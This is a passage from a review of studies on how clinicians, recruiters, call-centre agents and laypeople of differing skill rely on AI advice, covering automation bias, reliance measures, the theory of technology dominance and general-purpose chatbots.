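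Hedman and colleagues also measured automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice. They divided the number of times people gave up a right answer after wrong advice by the number of times they kept it. This ratio fell with experience, from 1.4 for students to 0.9 for the most experienced doctors. Wrong advice still misled the most experienced doctors, although the researchers conclude that it did not. A ratio of 0.9 means that these doctors gave up a right answer 47% of the time after wrong advice, and their accuracy on the three pictures fell by 20 points, slightly more than the students' did.

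Experience did seem to improve people's judgement of advice. A second ratio in the study covers cases where the AI was right and the person had been wrong. Together, the two ratios imply that students followed about 48% of the correct advice they disagreed with and were misled by 58% of the wrong advice. For the most experienced doctors, the figures were about 60% and 47%. These doctors had fewer mistakes to correct but were better at telling which advice to take, which may be why they gained as much as everyone else. Claim (c), that more expert users need a better AI, can be wrong in this situation. However, the rates for wrong advice come from only three pictures, which people found hard even without AI.

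An autism study found a larger difference between trainees and trained clinicians, but its sample was tiny. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians, about half of whom had completed their medical training, whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each read four sets of real medical records, two of them with software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. Clinicians made the right decision 67% of the time without the software, 62.5% when the software was right and 40% when it was wrong.

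When the suggestion was wrong, trainees made the right decision in none of four cases and trained clinicians in four of six. The researchers report that training significantly changed the effect of wrong advice. But if training made no difference, all four right decisions would still fall to the trained clinicians about 7% of the time. One of the two records with a wrong suggestion also contained a sentence, left in by accident, that gave the child's diagnosis. The result is therefore only weak evidence that novices are easier to mislead.

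### One experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, first described in a 2023 working paper. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, with and without an AI's estimates and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that uses only the X-ray. The researchers scored the readings against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

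The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average performance did not improve. AI support improved performance when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and worsened it when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure themselves, but worsened the performance of those who had confidently ruled a finding out. Agarwal and colleagues blame radiologists for giving the AI too little weight and neglecting the overlap between its evidence and their own. They calculate that unless radiologists can unlearn these habits, it would be best to give most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

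An average effect of zero can hide gains for some clinicians and losses for others. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined this variation among 140 of the same radiologists. After allowing for chance, AI support reduced error by 0.47 points on a 100-point scale for the half who benefited most and increased it by 0.36 points for the other half. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools were together almost useless for predicting who would benefit. Error fell by 0.07 points in the group predicted to gain more and by 0.09 points in the other group.

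Measured skill did not reliably predict benefit either when Yu and colleagues used separate cases to measure the two. When they used the same cases for both, regression to the mean produced a strong link, and each extra point of unaided error seemed to add roughly a third of a point of benefit. Sorting doctors by years of experience avoids this distortion, because luck on a test doesn't change how long a doctor has worked.

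Martin later found a link between lower accuracy and larger gains in the full group of 227, but it was not significant in a group of 140 that Martin selected to approximate the earlier sample. Martin also scored yes-or-no answers, while Yu and colleagues mainly scored probabilities. Any effect of skill in this experiment is small enough to depend on the choice of sample and scoring method.

The size of the AI's error on a particular case made a far bigger difference. AI estimates within 20 points of the specialists' average reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points, while the rare estimates that were more than 80 points off increased it by 17 points.

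### Who can resist wrong advice?

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on this question in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists with little, moderate or great experience rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

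When the AI's suggestions were correct, inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 81% and very experienced readers 82%. When the suggestions were wrong, the figures fell to 20%, 25% and 46%. Experience therefore mattered much more when the AI was wrong, although even the most experienced group rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.

How much a clinic gains from an experienced reader should then depend on how often its AI fails. At these rates, very experienced readers would be nine to ten points ahead of inexperienced ones with an AI that is right 70% of the time, but only about four points ahead with one that is right 95% of the time. In practice, readers might check a more reliable AI less carefully. Even so, the result suggests the opposite of claim (c). If the manager mainly worries that wrong advice will mislead her staff,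 the novices are the ones who need a very accurate AI.

The experiment can't show who gains most overall, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and there are no unaided scores to compare with. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, also warns against applying the percentages directly to hospitals, since the AI was simulated.

Later experiments have found a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, including some scans that the AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 wrongly flagged scans as unremarkable without the AI and seven with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

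Measuring only diagnostic accuracy may also understate the harm. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave residents wrong AI risk estimates in breast imaging. In 19% of the cases where residents still chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's treatment or follow-up plan to fit the AI's estimate. A study that scored only the category would have counted those cases as correct.

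Reliance can also change over time, which single-session experiments can't detect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. Two years add little to a long career, so the fall probably had more to do with familiarity with this tool than with general experience. The agreement rates don't show whether the radiologists or the AI was right, so the radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking it.

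### A trial of a whole screening programme

A large Swedish trial reported clear benefits from AI in breast screening, although these experiments might suggest it would help little (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, *The Lancet*). *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast imaging from the same year, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists.

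The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard procedure, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. AI support also reduced the radiologists' workload.

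The trial doesn't contradict the experiments, because it compared two ways of running a screening service. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. The benefit could have come from better advice, from sending the riskiest images to two readers, or from both. A service might improve even if no radiologist became better at judging the AI's suggestions.

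The researchers also randomized patients rather than radiologists, so comparing the two groups of women shows whether the new procedure works, but not whether novice readers gained more from it than experienced ones. A hospital with a similar screening programme has good reason to consider the Swedish procedure, but the trial can't help the clinic's manager decide which of her doctors should see an AI's advice.

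The trial is more relevant to claim (a), that teams should look for tasks where moderate performance is already useful. Sorting mammograms resembles the clinic's idea of using its 75% model to order the reading queue. If the AI wrongly gives a cancer a low risk score, a radiologist still reads the image and may catch it. The trial did not test how accurate the AI had to be for the sorting to work.

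### Can rank or years stand in for skill?

Applying the guideline requires knowing how accurate a user is on the task, and years of experience are a poor substitute. More and less experienced dermatologists were almost equally accurate. Swedish medical students matched doctors with six to ten years' experience, and only doctors with at least 11 years did better, by five points. Without AI, individual professional radiologists studied by Yu and colleagues caught anywhere from 20% to 93% of abnormalities. Some of that spread is chance, but it is far wider than any gap between career stages in the other studies.

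Using years of experience to decide who gets AI support can even lead to the wrong choice. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* (2025), a lung cancer study, the radiologist with 26 years' experience improved significantly with AI. The one with 15 years' experience, who was more accurate to begin with, did not. A manager who assumed that the less experienced radiologist needed more help would have given the AI to the wrong person. The study had only these two readers, so it is little more than an illustration.

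Seniority may be more useful for predicting which clinicians will be most accurate with AI than which will gain most from it. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that junior clinicians with AI did worse than senior clinicians with AI after adjustment for the type of scan. Without that adjustment, seniority made no significant difference.

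More experienced clinicians also seem to be better at resisting wrong advice. The mammography, aneurysm and autism studies all suggest this, as does the eardrum study's measure of automation bias. The samples are small and the advice was often artificial, but the agreement across four kinds of diagnosis is encouraging. The clinic's manager could reasonably guess from a staff list alone that her students need more protection from the model's mistakes than her specialists do, but she could not tell from it which of her doctors are close to 75% accurate, which claim (b) would require her to know.

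To find that out, she would have to test them, and short tests are not precise enough. A doctor whose true accuracy is 68% would have to read about 180 cases before the margin of error fell to seven points, the gap between that doctor and the model. Yu and colleagues recommend also measuring how each radiologist performs with the AI, on cases like those the radiologist will see in practice, which adds to the work. A quicker first step is to give everyone a short test and average the scores within each grade. If the grades are only a few points apart, she can't choose by rank and will need the longer tests for individual doctors.

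## Who follows the AI too much, and who too little?

Two doctors who are each right 68% of the time can get different results from the clinic's model, which is right 75% of the time, depending on how they rely on it. A doctor who defers to the model whenever it disagrees with her will be right 75% of the time, while one who never defers will stay at 68%. If the doctors' mistakes are independent of the model's, one who always knew when to defer would be right 92% of the time.

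### Measuring reliance

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, use three common measures:

- *Switch rate*: of the cases where the user's first answer differs from the AI's, the share where the user switches to the AI's answer.
- *Over-reliance*: of the cases where the AI is wrong, the share where the user's final answer is also wrong.
- *Under-reliance*: of the cases where the AI is right, the share where the user's final answer is wrong.

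Suppose a junior doctor is right 68% of the time on her own. When she disagrees with an AI, she follows its advice 80% of the time if it is correct and 40% of the time if it is wrong. The table shows how she would score with three AIs if she kept following advice at these rates and her mistakes were independent of theirs.

| | AI right 55% of the time | AI right 75% | AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
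| Switch rate | 55% | 63% | 72% |
| Over-reliance | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Under-reliance | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Her mistakes corrected, per 100 cases | 14 | 19 | 23 |
| New mistakes caused, per 100 cases | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Final accuracy | 70% | 80% | 88% |

Her switch rate rises because a better AI is more often right when they disagree. A researcher who looked only at switch rates would conclude that she trusts the better AI more. Her over-reliance and under-reliance scores stay the same, but that 59% is a serious problem with the weakest AI and a minor one with the best.

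The over-reliance score has a different weakness, which is that novices score higher than experts even if the AI influences nobody. A student who is right 51% of the time and never looks at the AI is still wrong on 49% of the cases the AI gets wrong, so he scores 49% for over-reliance. A specialist who also ignores the AI scores 12%.

Counting only the cases where the user and the AI first disagreed avoids the problem. Raees and Papangelis describe two such measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that a user accepts after first being wrong, and relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a user rejects after first being right. These correspond to *c* and 1 − *w* in the formula for joint accuracy. Of the 22 studies in their review, ten report the first measure, nine report the second, and 13 report over-reliance. Both measures require the user to give an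 answer before seeing the advice, as 20 of the studies did in at least one experiment.

### Clinicians keep their own answers

The seven sets of diagnoses that Campagner and colleagues analysed include first answers, so it is possible to calculate both rates from their counts.

| | AI | Correct advice followed, after a wrong first answer | Wrong advice followed, after a right first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
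| Spinal X-rays | Real | 81% | 10% |
| Colon lesions | Real | 77% | 36% |
| Heart traces | Simulated | 41% | 14% |
| Gut bleeding | Simulated | 37% | 15% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | Simulated | 34% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 34% | 22% |
| Knee scans | Simulated | 16% | 9% |

In five of the seven, clinicians who had answered wrongly usually kept their answer after seeing correct advice. In the four that failed to achieve complementarity, clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,339 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 169 times. These totals are hard to reconcile with the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues blame, since the clinicians were much too reluctant to accept the AI's corrections.

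In every dataset, they were at least one and a half times as likely to follow correct advice as wrong advice. They had some ability to judge the advice, but needed a lot of convincing to change their minds.

Clinicians followed most of the correct advice only in the two datasets that used a real AI. This could be a coincidence, because the tasks and the clinicians differed too. But if clinicians found the simulated advice less convincing, experiments with simulated AI may exaggerate how stubborn experts are.

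This kind of reluctance makes claim (c), that more expert users need a better AI, matter less in practice. The clinicians looking for gut bleeding were right 73% of the time on their own, and their AI was right 83%. If they kept responding to the AI's advice in the same way and their mistakes were independent of the AI's, increasing its accuracy to 95% would raise theirs by only about 2.5 percentage points. Most of the additional correct advice would go to clinicians who were already right or who wouldn't take it.

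### Laypeople take good and bad suggestions

People without relevant expertise seem to have a different problem. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested graduate-level science or comprehension of long stories, while others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 69% of the test questions, and a majority vote of people recruited online was right on 50%. These figures exclude one source that was too easy for the AI.

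The researchers then gave new participants help with the questions the model was least confident about. Each participant saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. The final analysis covers 122 of these questions, and the model's own answer was right on 46.

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without suggestions | 43.5% | 19.3% |
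| Accuracy with suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Adopted a suggestion | 77% | 61% |

Participants' overall accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. Nearly all of the reliable gain came from questions the model got right, and the five-point rise on the others was not statistically significant. Participants were somewhat less willing to adopt the model's suggestion when it was wrong, but most still did.

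The 77% and 61% don't measure the theory's *c* and *w*. Participants gave no answer before seeing the suggestions, so the figures include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. Participants could also adopt a suggestion that wasn't the model's preferred answer. When the model was right, 77% adopted a suggestion but only 61% answered correctly, presumably because some picked the second suggestion.

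When the model was wrong, people who rejected its suggestions were right only 29% of the time, compared with 22% for those who adopted one. If a question has many possible answers, a novice can correctly distrust the AI and still not know the right answer. Anyone who recognises bad advice on a yes-or-no question also knows the right answer, so calculations that assume two answers often overstate how easily novices can correct an AI.

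The same people also rejected good suggestions. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions, both suggestions were wrong and the majority answered incorrectly, although the majority without suggestions had been right. On another 20, one of the suggestions was correct and the majority still missed it. In some of these, the correct answer was the second suggestion, and participants seem to have settled on the first.

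Xu and colleagues attribute much of this to the effort that checking takes. With a suggestion about a long story, readers knew what to look for and could find the passage that confirmed it. On tedious logic puzzles, a wrong suggestion gave people a reason to skip the careful work that would have led them to the right answer. Novices may therefore cope well with an imperfect AI on tasks where its answers are quick to confirm, as the guidelines for choosing tasks suggest.

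The adoption rates may not apply to ordinary use, because the study used questions that were hard for the model. Participants in both conditions could search the web and use other AI tools, so those without suggestions weren't entirely unaided. None were recruited as experts in the subjects of the questions, and the researchers point out that experts might do much better on the graduate-level science.

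### Harder tasks and less accurate suggestions

A task can also become harder without requiring more knowledge. In *Guided By AI*, Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) asked 500 people to look through 2,000 social media posts on a map of a fictional city and flag those that mentioned illness. An AI learned from their choices and suggested more posts. About 36% of the posts were relevant in the easy version and 9% in the hard one. People accepted more suggestions in the hard version, although the suggestions were less accurate there.

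Ha and colleagues call this over-reliance, but accepting more suggestions may have been sensible. When only 9% of posts are relevant, a suggestion that is right a third of the time is almost four times as likely to be relevant as a post opened at random. A user should compare the AI with what she could do without it, and the hard version made working without it less effective too. People who used the suggestions also looked at more posts and a wider variety of them.

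The researchers describe an earlier experiment in which people who knew a task well reported more trust in the AI but followed its advice less. A manager who surveyed her staff about trust could therefore misjudge who was following the advice.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

One remedy is to tell users how often the AI is right. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 94 participants, recruited from universities, who judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. Each participant saw 192 pairs in four blocks. One block had no AI. In the other three, participants also saw the output of a face-recognition model, labelled as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. All three labels referred to the same model, which was right about 93% of the time.

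Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the three labels. They did significantly better with AI than without it when the label read 95% or "unknown", but the improvement narrowly missed significance when it read 70%. They may have accepted more wrong answers from the "95%" model and rejected more right ones from the "70%" model, but these effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

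Whether the AI was right on a particular pair mattered far more. Participants were about 19 points less accurate when it was wrong, and 29 points less accurate in a later experiment with 75 people. That experiment also tested showing people the model's similarity score for the two faces. The score raised accuracy by about one point overall, and only on pairs where the model was right. It made people more confident in their answers but didn't help them catch the model's mistakes.

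The photographs may explain part of these drops. The model's mistakes clustered near its cut-off between "same" and "different", so many of the pairs it got wrong may also have been harder for people than the pairs they are compared with. Only 14 of the 192 pairs in the first experiment came with wrong advice. The fairest test would compare how people did on those 14 pairs with and without the AI.

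A third experiment, with 78 people, included conditions in which mismatched faces were as rare as they might be at a border. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches. But people were more inclined to answer "same" when mismatches were rare, and at a border that answer could let through a traveller using somebody else's passport.

In all three experiments, the average participant with AI did worse than the AI alone, because people rejected some of its correct answers and accepted some wrong ones. Professionals might not do better. Kokje and colleagues cite earlier evidence that even experienced passport officers are not necessarily better at matching faces than the general public. Specially trained forensic examiners are better, so job title is again an unreliable guide to skill.

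### Misjudging one's own skill

Even a user who believes the AI's stated accuracy has to compare it with her own, which few people know. Suppose each user always follows whichever she thinks is more accurate, her own judgment or the AI's. A student at the clinic who is right 51% of the time but thinks he is right 80% of the time will ignore the model, which is right 75% of the time, and lose 24 percentage points of accuracy. A specialist who is right 88% of the time but thinks the figure is 70% will follow the model and lose 13 points. A user who chooses wrongly always loses the difference between her accuracy and the AI's.

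This is a new argument for claim (b), that an AI should go to users who are about as accurate as it is. A junior doctor with 68% accuracy who overrates herself in the same way loses only seven points. People close to the AI's level are the most likely to misjudge whether they or the AI is better, but the mistake reduces their accuracy the least. This supports equal accuracy as a way to avoid large losses, but not as a way to achieve large gains. A clinic could avoid the student's loss more directly by showing him his test score.

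People's misjudgment of their own skill deserves more study than it has received. Raees and Papangelis list self-assessment among the factors that worsened reliance, but they cite only one experiment, by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), whose title gives an "illusion of human competence" as the cause. The experiment by Caplin and colleagues on guessing ages from faces offers some support, since people with low ability tended to be worse at judging how often they were right. Students who overrate themselves may therefore be more common than specialists who underrate themselves, and they also have more to lose.

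### When the AI is too good to check

A user's habits can change with the AI's quality. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made worse decisions. Dell'Acqua explains this with a formal model of incentives, in which checking an AI's work is less often worthwhile as the AI improves, so people check less.

A better AI can lower the accuracy of the final decisions. Suppose a wrong decision is ten times as bad for a recruiter as the effort of checking one recommendation, and that checking catches half of the AI's mistakes. Checking is then worth the effort only if the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time. If the AI is right 79% of the time, she checks every recommendation and makes the right decision in 89.5% of cases. If it is right 81% of the time, she stops checking and her accuracy drops to 81%. Without checking, she does as well as she did with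 the weaker AI only once the AI is right 89.5% of the time.

In this example, a firm would be better off with the 79% AI than with one between 80% and 89%, so a more accurate AI isn't always the better match. The problem is limited to that range, because an AI that is right 95% of the time beats all of these even if nobody checks it. It also depends on how much mistakes harm the recruiter personally. If a wrong decision were 20 times as bad for her as the effort of a check, she would keep checking until the AI reached 90%. Firms that care more about mistakes than their recruiters do can change the recruiters' incentives instead of buying less accurate software.

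The experiment fits this account, but it is weaker evidence about experts than the word "recruiters" implies. According to Collins, the recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills. Professional recruiters may not be especially good at this. Collins also quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with the high-quality AI did worse than those with no AI. If so, the better AI made its users less accurate than they would have been without it, which is a stronger effect than the simple example predicts. Lower effort could explain this only if the recruiters relied on the AI in cases where their own judgement was better.

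A face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, described by Kokje and colleagues, offers some support. Participants first saw only correct predictions and received feedback on their answers. Afterwards they relied on the AI more and made more errors when it was wrong. People seem to stop checking an AI after a run of successes, even though that is weak evidence that it never fails. If a clinic introduced its model on a batch of easy cases, its doctors could learn to rely on it too much.

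### A weak AI with a different job

A weak AI may do better if it doesn't recommend anything. Ma and colleagues had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, a task on which people are right about 80% of the time. Some participants worked with an AI that was right on 90% of the items and others with one that was right on 65%, and the researchers told them which. Each AI also had one of three roles:

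- The *recommender* named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The *analyzer* highlighted evidence for and against every category and marked the two likeliest, without recommending either.
- The *devil's advocate* argued against the participant's first answer, even when the AI agreed with it.

With the 90% AI, people were most accurate when it made recommendations. With the 65% AI, they were most accurate on average when it acted as an analyzer, although only the analyzer's lead over the devil's advocate was statistically significant. The analyzer also reduced over-reliance compared with recommendations from the same AI. The devil's advocate made people less likely to repeat the 65% AI's mistakes too, but it led some to abandon correct answers that matched the AI's own, and people didn't want to keep using it.

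The 65% AI was about 15 points less accurate than its users, so a rule based on accuracy alone would exclude it for these users. Yet the words it pointed to as evidence seem to have been more useful than the categories it chose. This supports a version of claim (a), that moderate performance is enough for some tasks, because the required performance depends on what the AI has to produce. An AI that points to relevant words can be useful even if it gets the category wrong.

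The experiment is too small to establish this firmly. Each of the six groups had between 20 and 30 people, and Ma and colleagues call the study exploratory. The better AI, which was 90% accurate, made only two mistakes on the 20 news items. The over-reliance score for this AI therefore depends on how each person handled those two items, which may have been unusually confusing.

### The theory of technology dominance

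Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed a theory of these problems in 1998, when the intelligent systems that professionals used were mostly programs built to reproduce experts' reasoning. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) explains that the theory addresses when professionals of different skill levels will rely on such a system, whether their decisions then succeed or fail, and how long-term use affects their abilities.

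The theory holds that decisions improve when the system's expertise matches the user's. When the system is much more expert than the user, she can't evaluate its advice, so it dominates the decision and the risk of a bad decision rises. Taken at face value, the theory implies that a clinic should give its best diagnostic AI to specialists and keep it away from students.

As the theory predicts, novices are more vulnerable to the AI's mistakes. Inexperienced readers of mammograms did much worse than experienced ones when the suggested rating was wrong, and the laypeople tested by Xu and colleagues usually adopted suggestions even when the model had failed. Most of the clinical data also fit the theory's prediction that experienced people rely less on a system, but in the Swedish eardrum study, the most experienced doctors accepted more of the correct advice than students did.

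In Stall Catchers and in the age-guessing experiment, the least skilled users gained the most from an accurate AI. This is evidence against the matching rule, because those users would have lost the most if a large gap in expertise made decisions worse overall. The theory correctly describes the cases where the AI is wrong, but a good AI is usually right, and when it is, novices benefit from deferring to it.

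The rule may still hold where the AI's rare mistakes are very harmful, or where the cases differ from those it was tested on. A specialist might notice the change, while a student who had learned only to copy the AI would not. Most experiments count every mistake equally and use a fixed set of cases, so they can't detect this kind of harm.

They also can't test the theory's answer to the third question. TheorizeIt, a reference site for theories about information systems, lists two of the theory's long-term predictions: continued use of a decision aid will erode auditors' skills in the area where they use it, and widespread use over many years will slow the growth of knowledge in the whole field. In the 2023 published version of their paper, Sutton and colleagues argue that advances in design have made some of the theory's original concerns worse. The recruiters' results hint at the first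 effect, since those with the weaker AI improved with practice and those with the better one didn't, but 44 job applications are too few to show what would happen over a career.

If the long-term prediction is correct, it changes which users should get an AI. The students who gain the most from the clinic's model today still have to learn to diagnose without it. A manager who judged the model by this year's accuracy would give it to those students first, and in ten years she might have fewer specialists able to correct it.

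### Expertise is missing from most studies

To learn who follows the AI too much, researchers need to compare people of different skill on tasks of different difficulty. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers seldom relate either factor to measured reliance. Studies that record expertise mostly use participants' own ratings, which are unreliable if people misjudge their skill. About 45% of the studies used tasks unrelated to what the participants knew.

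More of the studies also measured over-reliance (thirteen) than under-reliance (eight). That focus makes sense for novices, but the clinical counts suggest that experts more often rely on AI too little. If researchers mostly test novices for over-reliance, they will design interfaces that make people more sceptical of AI, which could make clinicians like the knee radiologists even less accurate.

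Most of the measures assume that advice is right or wrong and that the user accepts or rejects it. This works for a diagnosis, but a doctor who asks a language model to draft a letter may keep half of it, rewrite a third and miss one false sentence. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have barely begun to measure reliance on such output. Studies also rarely track how the same people's reliance changes over time, so the manager has little evidence about whether her doctors' habits from their first week with the model will last.

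## Does matching still make sense when the AI outperforms most of its users?

So far the clinic's manager has had one model with one accuracy figure for one task. By late 2026 her doctors probably also have a general-purpose chatbot open on another screen. It may answer medical questions better than the students and, on some questions, better than the specialists. She didn't choose the tasks it supports, and it has no single accuracy figure that she can compare with her doctors' scores.

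### One model, many accuracies

A general-purpose model can be excellent at one task and poor at another. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was right on 98% of short factual questions, 81% of questions about long stories and 19% of questions from a very hard academic exam. The majority vote of people recruited online was right on 82%, 61% and 13%. On one of the three sets about detecting deception, the people were slightly more accurate than the model. Newer models would score higher, but a model's average score across all these tasks would still be a poor guide to its performance on any one of them.

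Users, as well as design teams, choose which tasks to give an AI. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on how urgently patients need care, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician. Most of these users have no medical training to help them judge the answer.

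People who choose their own tasks can get very different accuracy from the same model. Suppose a chatbot is right on 98% of routine questions and 60% of unusual ones. A student who asks nine routine questions for every unusual one gets a correct answer 94% of the time. A specialist already knows the routine answers and asks only when she is stuck, so seven in ten of her questions are unusual and she gets a correct answer 71% of the time. The harder questions that more expert users ask are a new argument for claim (c), that these users need a better AI.

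The outputs are longer too. A diagnosis is one answer, but a referral letter may contain 20 factual statements. If each is right 97% of the time and the mistakes are independent, only 54% of letters contain no errors. For 95% of letters to be free of errors, each statement would have to be right 99.7% of the time. Somebody also has to find the wrong statement, which takes more skill than comparing two diagnoses. Many applications of pre-trained models that need only moderate performance avoid this problem by letting users pick from options they can judge quickly.

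### Call-centre agents and consultants

The best field evidence broken down by skill level comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 agents while their company phased in an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats, which agents could ignore. Some agents got the assistant later than others, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

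Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work. The most experienced and most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In the 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for novices at 34%.

They also found signs that the assistant was passing on the methods of the best agents. If so, the theory of information overlap explains the pattern well, since the top agents already knew most of what the assistant offered. The novices also seem to have learned from it. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during outages than before they got it.

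A company that judges an AI assistant only by speed and customer ratings may not learn whether it solves customers' problems. In a field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but it did not reduce the number of customers who came back within three days. It also disrupted the workflow of the top agents.

In both studies the AI was at least a reasonable guide to the task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) also tested what happens when it isn't. The study gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI finished 12% more, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher than those without it. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, and those above average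 by 17%.

The researchers had chosen another task because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. On this problem, these highly selected professionals had better judgement than the model. A manager who had matched them to GPT-4 by its performance on the first 18 tasks would have had no warning that it was likely to fail on this one.

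GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models might well solve that problem. But AI performance is still uneven, a pattern called a jagged frontier in the consultants' study. In 2026, researchers at Google use the same term for models that help prove major theorems but still miscount objects in a picture. As models improve, their failures become rarer and harder to predict, so users get less practice in noticing them.

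### Do users want an AI at their own level?

*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) compared the expertise of user and AI in 25,033 English conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, from June 2024. GPT-4-Turbo rated each side of a conversation on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It rated 64% of users as novices and 7% as proficient or expert. It rated the chatbot as proficient or expert in 77% of conversations, and higher than its user in 80%.

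Users at every level were generally more satisfied when the chatbot answered at a high level of expertise. If they had preferred an AI at their own level, satisfaction should have peaked where the two levels were equal. Satisfaction fell when the user was more expert than the chatbot, and it was negative on average once the gap reached one level. This counts against claim (b), that an AI should go to users who are about as accurate as it is, and fits claim (c).

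The correlation between the gap in expertise and satisfaction depended on the task. It was almost zero (−0.04) for simple requests, such as recalling a fact, and −0.29 for complex ones, such as analysing or creating something. The latter would account for about 8% of the variation in satisfaction.

Conversations were longer when the user and the AI had equal levels of expertise. Palta and colleagues treat the number of words a user writes as a sign of engagement, and suggest that chatbots should balance high expertise with a closer match to the user's. But people also write more when they have to explain themselves again, so length is weak evidence that a conversation went better.

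Satisfaction is also a poor stand-in for accuracy. A novice may be satisfied with a fluent wrong answer. A language model estimated the satisfaction scores from the text of the conversations, and the sample excluded everyone who stopped after a single exchange, including those who got what they needed at once. The chatbot also wrote as if users knew more than they did in 57% of conversations, and underestimated them in 4%. Users may like an answer pitched above their level, but they will find it harder to check.

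### Strong models that did not lift novices

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that people should gain a lot just by asking a model that knows far more than they do. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read medical scenarios and had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home.

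When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right course of action 56% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% and 44% of the time, no better than the group without them. Participants often left out important details when describing the symptoms, and they didn't always pick up the right condition when a model mentioned it.

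Users working with the model were about 60 points less accurate than the model alone. The formula for joint accuracy can't represent this drop because it assumes the AI is equally accurate for every user. A chatbot's answer depends on the question, and people who don't know which symptoms matter ask worse questions. The models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

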